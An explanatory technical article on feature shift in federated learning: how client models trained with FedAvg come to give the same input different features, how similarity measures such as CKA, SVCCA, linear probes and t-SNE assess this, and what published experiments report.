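# Feature shift across federated clients: why client models give the same input different features

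## Federated averaging and the meaning of feature shift

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data held by many parties without collecting the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a server. The server averages the copies into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients, and the cycle repeats.

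Clients start each round with identical copies of the model, which then diverge during training. If two clients' copies process the same photograph at the end of a round, their inner layers produce different lists of numbers. These numbers are the photograph's features, and the difference between the two lists is feature shift. The server averages the copies parameter by parameter, which works best when the parameter at a given position plays the same role in every copy, so a large shift may mean the averaged model will work poorly. Researchers also use "feature shift" for other things, mostly differences in the clients' data, and distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of the training procedure.

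### One round of FedAvg

The standard procedure is federated averaging (FedAvg). McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind.

1. The server holds the global model, with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random subset of the clients and sends $w_t$ to each.
2. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches. For each batch $b$ it takes one step of gradient descent, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size.
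3. After a fixed number of passes over its data, the client sends its parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ back.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by its share of the examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the clients that took part, and $n$ is their total number of examples. If two clients took part, one with 300 examples and the other with 100, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

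Step 2 can be long. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 240 gradient steps before sending its model to the server. If every client instead took a single step on all its data, averaging the models would be equivalent to averaging the gradients, and the server would get the same result as one step on the pooled data. This equivalence fails from the second step on, because each client then computes its gradient at parameters that its own data have already changed. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) centres its analysis on this dependence.

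The common start affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the two classifiers had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. FedAvg gives clients a common start by restarting each one from $w_t$ in every round.

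### Extractor and classifier

A network that classifies images can be split at its last layer. The layers before it form the feature extractor $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers. The last layer is the classifier, which holds one weight vector $\varphi_c$ for each class $c$. The score for class $c$ is the inner product $\varphi_c \cdot f(x)$, usually plus a constant. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and *FedFA* (Zhou, Zhang and Tsang, 2022) both split the network this way.

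The extractor is much larger than the classifier. One of the digit networks that McMahan and colleagues used has 1,663,370 parameters and a last hidden layer of 512 units. The extractor therefore turns each image into 512 numbers, and the classifier turns those into ten scores. The classifier has 5,130 of the parameters, and the extractor has the rest. FedAvg averages both parts in the same way.

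The score is an inner product, so the classifier multiplies each feature by the weight in the same position and sums the results. A feature vector can therefore be interpreted only together with those weights. If the extractor changes but the classifier doesn't, the scores can change even when the new features separate the classes as well as the old ones.

### Label skew and input shift

Clients' data differ in several ways, two of which come up often. Client $i$'s data distribution is $P_i(x, y) = P_i(x \mid y)\,P_i(y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is its label.

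Label skew means that $P_i(y)$ differs between clients while $P(x \mid y)$ is the same. The clients hold the classes in different proportions, but a given class looks alike on all of them. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of kangaroos, which live only in Australia or in zoos, so a phone's location largely determines which animals its owner photographs.

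Under input shift, inputs of the same class follow different distributions on different clients. For example, two hospitals may treat the same cancers at the same rates but use scanners with different contrast, so $P_i(x \mid y)$ differs while $P(y)$ is shared. Some authors instead define input shift as a difference in $P_i(x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ shared. That definition can also include a client with only cats and a client with only dogs, which is label skew, so it is clearer to test whether inputs differ within one class.

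Real client datasets probably mix both and also differ greatly in size. Experimenters want to vary one thing at a time, so they usually split an ordinary dataset artificially. To create input shift, the benchmark in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) adds a different level of random noise to each client's images, or gives different clients handwriting from different people.

Researchers usually simulate label skew with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) draw each client's class proportions $q$ from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the skew. Each client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, and collapses to a single class as $\alpha$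 approaches zero. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each. In the most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached 30.1 percent accuracy, compared with 86.0 percent for a model trained in one place.

Values of $\alpha$ are not directly comparable between papers that use the Dirichlet distribution differently. The *Data Silos* benchmark reverses the scheme of Hsu and colleagues by taking one class at a time and splitting that class's images over the clients. This makes the clients unequal in size as well as in class mix. The same parameter value also gives roughly twice the spread under the scheme of Hsu and colleagues. With ten classes, ten clients and the parameter at 0.5, the standard deviation of a single share (whose mean is 0.1) is about 0.24 under their scheme and about 0.12 under the benchmark's, if the benchmark's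 notation is read in the usual way, with a parameter of 0.5 for every client. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, describes values from 0.1 to 0.5 as generally highly skewed, which is fair as a rule of thumb but does not account for this difference.

The random seed also affects how the data is divided among clients. *FedGPS* (2025) holds $\alpha$ at 0.1 and changes only the seed to obtain several distinct divisions. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the seeds, the classes each client holds and the client sizes along with $\alpha$.

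### The definition

Take two clients $a$ and $b$ whose models have the same architecture, with extractors $f_a$ and $f_b$ at the same moment in a round. Take one input $x$ and pass it through both. Such an input is a probe input, and it need not belong to either client. The feature shift between the two clients at $x$ is the vector

$$f_a(x) - f_b(x)$$

When a round begins, both extractors have the weights the server just sent, so the difference between their features is zero for every $x$. Local training then changes the two extractors differently, and this feature shift usually grows until the server averages the models and sends both clients the result, which resets the difference to zero.

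The difference depends on the probe input. Two extractors may produce similar features for street scenes and very different ones for faces, so any single figure for the feature shift between two clients is an average over a chosen set of inputs and varies with that choice. The length of the difference vector is only one way to compare features. Similarity scores such as CKA are designed to ignore part of the difference.

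Several groups have had this same quantity in view under other names. Zhou and colleagues speak of "feature inconsistency" and compute it by putting the same samples into all client models at the end of each round. Kumar, Garg and Sundaresan (2026), in *FedProIn*, a study of medical images, write of "feature drift", meaning that client models send identical images to distinct regions of feature space. Their training penalty compares each client with the global model instead of with another client: it is the squared distance between $f_a(x)$ and $f_g(x)$, where $f_g$ is the frozen extractor from the start of the round. The two comparisons are related by simple subtraction:

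$$f_a(x) - f_b(x) = \big(f_a(x) - f_g(x)\big) - \big(f_b(x) - f_g(x)\big)$$

If both clients move the features of $x$ by the same amount in the same direction, their features differ from the old global model's, but there is no feature shift between the clients. A penalty on the distance to the global model limits this ordinary, shared learning as well as the feature shift it is meant to prevent.

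With some methods, feature shift may not be zero at the start of a round. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) leaves batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network using the mean and spread of the data, out of the averaging. Each client keeps its own, so two extractors can differ before any local step. FedInit, one of the methods that Sun and Tao examine, starts each client slightly away from the global model, in the direction opposite to where that client last finished. In their two-client example, a moderate displacement of this kind brings the trained models closer together at the end of the round than an identical start does. The definition of feature shift applies to both methods without change.

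### Other things with the same or a similar name

When "feature shift" has a different meaning, it most often refers to input shift. Li and colleagues define it as a difference in $P_i(x)$ or in $P_i(x \mid y)$. Their "features" are the raw inputs, as in statistics, where a feature is any measured variable. *FRAug* (Chen, Frikha and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature distribution shift" and "non-IID features" in this sense, and *FEDFA* (Zhou and Konukoglu, 2023) uses "feature shift in clients' samples". (FEDFA stands for federated feature augmentation and is unrelated to the FedFA of Zhou, Zhang and Tsang, where "FA" stands for feature anchors.) Input shift exists before training starts, and its definition doesn't involve a model.

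*FedCiR* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses "feature shift" for the difference in the data and "representation divergence" for a consequence of it, written as $p(z \mid k, y, x) \neq p(z \mid k', y, x)$. The features $z$ depend on which client $k$ computes them, even when the input $x$ and the label $y$ are fixed. For deterministic extractors, representation divergence is the same as feature shift as defined above.

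A subtler confusion arises when researchers compare features of *different* samples from one class. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *FedPall*, say "feature drift" when samples of the same class have different feature distributions at different clients, and their formal definition is a difference in $P_i(x \mid y)$. Suppose client $a$ has a photograph $x$ of a dog and client $b$ a sketch $x'$ of a dog. The gap between their features has two parts:

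$$f_a(x) - f_b(x') = \big(f_a(x) - f_b(x)\big) + \big(f_b(x) - f_b(x')\big)$$

The first bracket is feature shift. The second is the difference between the features a single model gives a photograph and a sketch, and it can be large even when the first is zero. The *Data Silos* benchmark trained one model on two collections of digits, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers), and plotted the features. Within each class, the two collections were clearly separated, even though the same model produced all the features. A plot in which each client's own images form separate clusters is therefore not evidence of feature shift unless the same images have been run through both models.

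Client drift refers to the movement of model parameters. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) describe how each client starts from the common model and moves toward the optimum for its own data. The averaged model then moves toward the mean of the clients' optima, which is generally not the optimum for the data as a whole. They prove that this problem remains even when all clients take part and compute exact gradients. A common measure of drift, used for example in *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* (2025), is the mean distance between the clients' parameter updates and the average update.

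If two clients give the same input different features, their extractor parameters must differ, but different parameters can also produce the same features. For example, suppose a hidden unit in the extractor uses the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. Two clients can also differ only in the classifier, which doesn't affect the features. Gradients are an even less reliable guide to feature differences. Sun and Tao point out that the clients' gradients can be large and cancel out at an optimum of the global loss. All clients may hold the same model at that moment, and so compute the same features. Kumar and colleagues treat feature drift as one component of client drift, which is reasonable as long as nobody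 mistakes a measurement of one for a measurement of the other.

Feature shift is also distinct from change over time, because it compares two models at one moment. Clients' data change with the seasons, and the set of available clients changes with the hour, since phones tend to train at night while they charge. The term "concept drift" is ambiguous here, because *Advances and Open Problems* uses it for a difference in $P_i(x \mid y)$ between clients, while in most of machine learning it refers to a change over time.

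### Three hard cases

If two clients have exactly the same images but shuffle them independently, there is no label skew or input shift. The clients still take different gradient steps, reach different parameters and, in general, produce different features for the same probe. This is feature shift by the definition, which seems right because the server has to average these two models like any others. A non-zero measurement alone therefore doesn't show that differences in the data caused the shift. Showing that requires a comparison run in which the clients' data are alike and the number of local steps is the same.

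*Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) describes a system in which all clients use the same pre-trained extractor and never update it. Feature shift is therefore zero for every probe, however much the clients' images differ. Even without feature shift, two clients' images may have features in different parts of the space, and a classifier trained on one client's features may work poorly on the other's.

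Suppose $f_b$ computes exactly what $f_a$ computes, but with the first two of its three features swapped. Where $f_a(x)$ is (3, 0, 1), $f_b(x)$ is (0, 3, 1), and the difference is (3, −3, 0). If client $b$'s classifier weights are swapped to match, the two models give identical scores on every input. Their features contain the same information along different axes, which is called coordinate mismatch. The definition still counts this as feature shift because FedAvg averages parameters by position and has no step that would undo the swap, though one could argue that nothing of substance has shifted. If the swapped units are instead in an earlier layer of the extractor, and the next layer's weights are swapped to match, the final features are identical, so the feature shift is zero even though the parameters differ.

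## How to tell whether two models' features differ

To compare two clients' models, a researcher passes the same $n$ probe inputs through both. Client $a$'s features form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per feature, and client $b$'s form a matrix $Y$ of the same shape. Researchers use Euclidean or cosine distance to check whether the features differ at all, CKA to check whether they differ by more than a change of axes, and linear probing to check whether class information is missing. Papers also use SVCCA, an older relative of CKA, and t-SNE plots of the features. These measures can give conflicting results for the same two matrices because each ignores something different.

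### Distances

The Euclidean distance between $f_a(x)$ and $f_b(x)$ is the length of the feature-shift vector. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Both can be computed for a single probe input, but researchers usually average them over many. A Euclidean distance of 5 is large for feature vectors of length 6 but small for vectors of length 500, so it has to be compared with a reference distance, such as the distance between the features that one model gives two different inputs.

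Euclidean and cosine distance can both be large when two models' features differ only by a change of axes. Suppose client $a$ gives four probe inputs the features (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and client $b$ gives them the same features rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). The mean Euclidean distance is 2.12, compared with a mean feature length of 1.5, and the cosine distance is 1 for every input because the two vectors are perpendicular. The four points form the same shape in both models, so the difference is only coordinate mismatch. Neither distance alone can distinguish this from a change that destroys information.

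### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare networks. It compares the relations between inputs instead of the features themselves. The linear version, which is the usual one, has three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in $X$ and in $Y$.
2. For each model, take the inner product of every pair of rows. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, of how alike the model makes each pair of inputs.
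3. Treat each table as one long vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the two.

The result simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the rotation example the columns already have mean zero, and

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

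The squared entries of each matrix sum to 68, so CKA is $68/(\sqrt{68}\sqrt{68}) = 1$.

Rotating or reordering the feature axes doesn't change CKA, because it leaves every inner product unchanged. Multiplying all features by the same nonzero factor or adding the same vector to every feature vector doesn't change CKA either. A value below 1 means that no combination of these operations turns one model's features on the probe inputs into the other's, so their geometry differs.

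Two models' features can differ in geometry and still carry the same information. Suppose a third client, $c$, has $a$'s features with the second one multiplied by four: (2, 0), (0, 4), (−2, 0) and (0, −4). CKA between $a$ and $c$ is only $128/272$, or 0.47, although a linear classifier could undo the stretch by dividing one weight by four. The mean Euclidean distance is 1.5, smaller than for the rotation, and the cosine distance is zero. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states more generally that unequal scaling of features, or duplicate copies of some of them, can lower linear CKA between models that otherwise match.

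Federated learning studies apply CKA layer by layer. Luo and colleagues passed the same test images through ten clients' models, computed CKA for each pair of models at each of seven layers, and averaged over the pairs. The last layer is the classifier, so CKA there compares class scores rather than features.

### Why a high CKA does not mean that averaging will work

Two models can have a CKA of 1 between their features and still average badly, because FedAvg averages parameters position by position and CKA ignores position. Suppose the extractor's last layer is linear, and two clients' models are identical except that all the weights in that layer and in the classifier have opposite signs. The two sign changes cancel, so the models agree on the scores for each input, and CKA between their features is 1. But the averaged model has zero weights in both layers, so its scores are the same for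 every input. Clients that start from common weights are unlikely to differ this much, but CKA also misses smaller mismatches of this kind.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, a study of how small changes early in training make networks diverge, state the general rule: similar features are not sufficient for weight averaging to succeed. They measure the obstacle directly with the loss barrier. For parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and loss $\ell$, it is the largest value, over $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, of

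$$\ell(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

With two clients of equal size, FedAvg produces the model at $\alpha = 1/2$. Separate experiments on networks trained from different random starts suggest that CKA can be high even when the barrier is large. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between such networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider, while *REPAIR* (2022), a paper on merging networks, describes the barrier between them as typically large.

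### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, combined two older techniques, singular value decomposition and canonical correlation analysis. The first finds the directions along which a model's features vary most, and SVCCA keeps enough of them to cover 99 percent of the variance. The second finds a weighted sum of $a$'s directions and a weighted sum of $b$'s that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe inputs, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The SVCCA score is the mean of these correlations. Dropping the minor directions seems to matter little. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the top 25 directions that SVCCA found gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 features.

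Canonical correlation ignores every invertible linear map, which includes the fourfold stretch.

| Measure | Features rotated by 90° | Second feature multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Euclidean distance | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Mean cosine distance | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that this tolerance goes too far, even though a linear classifier can absorb any such map. They prove that a measure with this property can't tell feature sets apart once there are at least as many features as probe inputs, provided the inputs' feature vectors are linearly independent. Under that condition, canonical correlation couldn't distinguish two models with 512 features each using 500 images. SVCCA avoids this problem only to the extent that it drops directions. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction matters, because networks trained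 from different initial weights agree best on their largest directions.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared the measures on ten image networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts. Each measure was used to find, for every layer of one network, the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time and SVCCA at most 15.1 percent. The gap was much smaller on Transformers, the architecture behind language models, where every measure did reasonably well. Client models in a federated round start from the same weights, so this test is harsher than a comparison between them, and SVCCA's low score shouldn't rule it out for that use.

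### How far to trust a CKA value

The best-known criticism of CKA comes from Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They copied a network's features for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved all the features of one class away from the rest, in a direction that left the classes just as separable. CKA between the original and the copy fell quickly to zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single image's features far enough also collapsed the score. This happens because CKA compares tables of inner products, and an outlier's inner product with itself grows with the square of its distance until it outweighs every other entry. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that disturbing 2 percent of the points also drove CKA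 close to zero. It proposes comparing only the ranking of distances, which limits the effect of a few outliers.

CKA can also overstate similarity. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA scores, although their filters looked drastically different. They could also retrain a network to produce almost any chosen pattern of CKA values between its layers with little loss of accuracy.

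Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA, that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications, and that researchers should use several measures together. They are most concerned about models whose training nobody controlled. In a federated experiment the training is known, so deliberate manipulation is not a worry, but a displaced class still is, because label skew can leave a client without some classes. Low CKA between two such clients would correctly indicate that the geometry of their features differs, but that difference could come from one class and leave all the class information intact.

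Using too few probe inputs can also inflate CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated features get a positive CKA score, which grows with the ratio of features to inputs. For random features that vary equally in all directions, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 512 features, that is about 0.5 for 500 images and 0.05 for 10,000. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, which should make the bias smaller, but a study with few probe images will still tend to understate feature shift. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images.

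Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that the inputs no longer match, and recomputing the score many times. They count a score as similarity only if it is above nearly all the shuffled ones. Another correction, debiased CKA, removes the terms that compare an input with itself. It can fall below zero, so its values are not interchangeable with those of ordinary CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, adding noise to the features raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

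Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove its bias completely. They study the distance between the two tables of inner products instead of the cosine, and the square of that distance does have an unbiased estimator. Like CKA, the distance stays the same when one model's features are rotated, but unlike CKA it changes when they all double in length.

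### Linear probing

The measures so far don't use labels, so they can't show whether a model still separates cats from dogs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed testing this directly by freezing the network, training a new linear classifier, called a probe, on its features, and measuring the probe's accuracy on held-out data. Each model gets its own probe, so rotating or stretching the features doesn't lower the accuracy.

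A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can read the classes from the features. If the probe fails, the information may still be there, because a nonlinear classifier might find it. Alain and Bengio stress this difference between whether features contain information and whether a linear classifier can read it. Later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones, yet probes on later layers usually do better because the network has made the information easier to read.

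A good probe score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In their digit network, probes on layers with random, untrained weights cut the error from 8 percent to 2 percent, so a good score on an easy dataset may be weak evidence of what training achieved. Probes can also overfit when there are many features and few examples.

In federated learning, the most useful measure is often the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) trains a probe on the global model's features, using the full training set, and compares its accuracy with the model's. If the probe does much better, the features contain class information that the model's classifier does not use. The probe requires labelled examples of every class in one place, which real federated systems are designed to avoid, so the comparison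 is a tool for experiments.

### t-SNE plots

Many papers illustrate feature shift with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page. For each pair of points it computes a neighbour probability from their distance,

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

and then looks for positions on the page that give similar probabilities. Here the $x_i$ are feature vectors. The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to how crowded the surroundings of each point are, according to a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the expected number of close neighbours.

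A wide gap between clusters in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence of a large distance. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. If the distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 3 between them, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both makes the distances 31.6 and 31.8, so the clusters are barely separated, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to prove that any dataset with well-separated clusters has a barely separated counterpart with identical plots. The counterpart keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so the plot still gives some information about which points are near each other.

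A t-SNE plot also depends on its settings. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another, and at low perplexity the clusters looked equally spaced. Random noise also formed clumps. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and concluded that t-SNE is suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging how far apart clusters are or how separable classes are. Their conclusion about outliers is hard to reconcile with Bergam and colleagues' proof that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others.

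A plot of two client models' features for the same images can show one cluster per model even if the features differ only by a rotation. The width of the gap between the clusters doesn't measure the shift, so a paper that includes such a plot should also report CKA and the distance between the features in the original feature space.

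## Evidence that client models give the same input different features

Most measurements of feature shift come from simulations with small image classifiers. The researcher controls every client in a simulation, so they can easily pass the same test images through all the client models at the end of a round. In all of these experiments, the models give the same image different features, and the layer-by-layer studies find larger differences in later layers. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from uneven data, because some studies don't include a run with evenly distributed data.

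### Similarity falls with depth

In 2021, Luo and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg for 100 rounds. In each round, ten clients each made ten passes over their own images. One run used evenly distributed data, and another used a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$. After training, the researchers computed CKA between every pair of client models at each layer.

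With uneven data, the clients' models were less similar at every layer than with even data. Similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the classifier. Coordinate mismatch alone can't explain these results, because it doesn't lower CKA. Any two clients begin each round with a CKA of 1, so the differences developed within a single round of local training.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the classifier is the most biased layer because it is closest to the client's labels. The CKA result alone doesn't establish this, because the class scores compared at the last layer depend on both the features and the classifier's weights. Two clients with identical classifiers would still produce different scores if their features differed. The lengths of the classifier's weight vectors are better evidence. Early in training, a client's vectors were longer for the classes it had more images of. By the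 end, the classifiers trained on uneven data were still much more biased than those trained on even data.

The comparison between even and uneven data may also reflect different amounts of training. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues use the class-by-class version of the Dirichlet split, which also gives clients different amounts of data. Every client makes the same number of passes over its data, so a client with more images takes more gradient steps and can move further from the shared starting model. If the CKA study used the same split, unequal training lengths could explain some of the drop in similarity. A stricter control would keep the same unequal client sizes but give every client the same class mix.

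*Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of comparison with larger networks. One was ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and the other was ViT-S/12, a small vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and processes them in twelve blocks. Ten clients trained on CIFAR-10, making five passes over their local data per round. In both networks, deeper layers were less similar across clients, and settings with higher accuracy had higher similarity in those layers. CKA and accuracy were also positively related during training, but this is weak evidence that similarity improves accuracy, since both could rise because training is progressing.

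In the last stage of the ResNets, almost all clients were dissimilar from one another. In the eighth block of the transformers, the deepest one in the published client-by-client comparisons, only some clients had low similarity to the others. Averaging over pairs hides this difference. With ten clients, a mean CKA of 0.74 could come from ten models that all differ moderately, or from nine models that score 0.9 with each other and one that scores 0.1 with the rest.

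The transformer architecture may not be the reason for this, because Chan and colleagues trained the transformers for only 20 rounds, compared with 100 for the ResNets, and apparently started them from pre-trained weights. Their CKA scores also come from a single batch of test images. If that batch held 64 images, like their training batches, the scores are probably inflated, since unrelated random features with 512 dimensions would score about 0.89. The differences between settings are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

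Chan and colleagues also tested clients with five different architectures and found even lower similarity. In that setting, the server averaged only models of the same architecture, so many of the compared models had never shared weights. The differences between those models fall outside feature shift as defined here.

### Comparison with a centrally trained model

*FedBR* (Guo, Tang and Lin, 2023) compares a client's model with a centrally trained reference model. The client's images, $X_1$, come from classes 0 to 4, and a second set, $X_2$, comes from classes missing from the client's data. A single t-SNE plot shows both models' features for $X_1$ and the client model's features for $X_2$.

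The client and the reference model produced features for the same images in $X_1$ that formed two separate groups, even within one class. But the client's features for $X_1$ and $X_2$ fell into the same group, although the two sets had no classes in common. The client's classifier assigned every image in $X_2$ to one of the five classes it was trained on.

The separation between the two models in the t-SNE plot is hard to interpret, because rotating the features could alone produce it. The client's model seems to have been trained from scratch, without the shared starting weights that FedAvg provides, which makes it more likely that the two models' feature coordinates don't match.

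The overlap between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is more convincing, because t-SNE preserves neighbours more reliably than gaps. But the overlap is between one model's features for different images, so it isn't evidence of feature shift. It suggests that a client doesn't learn to separate classes that are missing from its data.

Guo and colleagues ran further tests that are closer to a federated round. They copied the reference extractor to the client, added a classifier with random weights and trained the client for 10 or 20 epochs (passes over its data). The client's features still moved away from the reference model's, and moved further after 20 epochs than after 10. The random classifier may have exaggerated the effect, because the extractor had to adapt to arbitrary weights, whereas a FedAvg client receives a classifier trained together with its extractor.

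Another test avoided this problem by copying the whole model, including the classifier. Guo and colleagues first trained the model on all of CIFAR-10 for 1, 3 or 10 epochs, reaching accuracies of 29.7, 38.7 and 49.3 percent. After ten epochs of local training, the client's features again differed clearly from those of its starting model. None of these starting models was close to fully trained, so the test gives little evidence about feature shift late in training. Some of the change in features could also come from learning that all clients would share.

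When the experiment was repeated with milder label skew, the client's features for $X_2$ still had no clear boundaries between classes, while the averaged model's classes became easier to distinguish as the clients' data became more balanced. These are visual judgments from t-SNE plots, so they are weak evidence.

### Feature shift as training converges

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested whether feature shift disappears once the global model stops improving. They measured the shift at the end of every round, with ten clients and two datasets. For label skew, they used FMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and gave each client two of the ten classes. For input shift, they used Mixed Digits, which combines five collections of digit images, and gave each client images from one collection.

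Zhou and colleagues recorded the mean distance between the clients' class features for the same samples and the similarity of the clients' classifier updates. As the global model converged, the features and classifier updates became only slightly more consistent under label skew and less consistent under input shift. The classifier updates were also less similar when the feature distances were larger, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a cycle in which each problem makes the other worse. The correlation is consistent with that interpretation, but uneven data could also cause both problems.

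Feature shift can persist after convergence because the global model can stop changing while local training still changes the client models. Suppose local training raises a parameter by 1 at one client and lowers it by 1 at another of equal size. Averaging returns the parameter to its old value, and the next round repeats the same changes. The global model therefore stays the same, but the two clients' values differ by 2 before every averaging step.

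The published curves compare the feature anchor method that Zhou and colleagues propose with MOON, which pulls local features toward the global model's. Features remained inconsistent under MOON, even though it is designed to reduce the inconsistency. Plain FedAvg would probably do no better, but the curves don't include it and so can't confirm this. Zhou and colleagues also report inconsistent features under other methods, based on t-SNE plots. In those plots, however, each client's features come from its own classes or its own digit collection, so the plots mix feature shift with differences between the images.

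The distance between feature vectors may have risen under input shift simply because the vectors became longer during training, or because of coordinate mismatch. There are no matching curves for evenly distributed data, so these curves can't show how much of the distance is due to label skew or input shift.

### Clients with evenly distributed data

Son, Kim and Chung (2021), in *Compare Where It Matters*, tested whether the layers differ when the clients' data are alike. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among ten clients and trained a small convolutional network for 20 rounds. They used the CIFAR-10 test images to compute CKA between each client's model and the global model at every layer. The early layers were similar, but the late layers were not. The late layers can therefore differ substantially even when the data are evenly divided.

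The clients trained separately for quite a long time. Under the paper's usual settings, each client makes ten passes over 5,000 images per round in batches of 128, which is about 390 gradient steps, with a fairly high learning rate of 0.1. Even when the data is split evenly, each client has a different random sample of images, and ten passes give it time to fit details particular to that sample. With fewer local steps, the late layers would probably differ less.

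Comparing clients with the global model makes the size of the effect harder to judge. If the global model is the new average of the clients, each client is partly compared with itself. Suppose the features of ten clients vary independently and equally around a common centre, and the averaged model's features are roughly the average of theirs. The mean squared distance between two clients is then $2/(1-1/10)$, or about 2.2, times that between a client and the average, so comparing clients with each other would probably have shown a larger difference. If the global model is instead the one from the start of the round, the comparison also includes learning that all the clients shared.

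A more recent study, *GC-Fed* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2025), compares even and uneven data with many more clients and much less local training. It divided CIFAR-10 among 200 clients, five of which took part in each round, and used a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. In every round, it computed CKA between the clients' models and the global model at each layer and averaged it over the clients. With FedAvg, similarity was lower when the data were uneven, even though each client took only about 25 gradient steps per round (five passes over an average of 250 images, in batches of 50).

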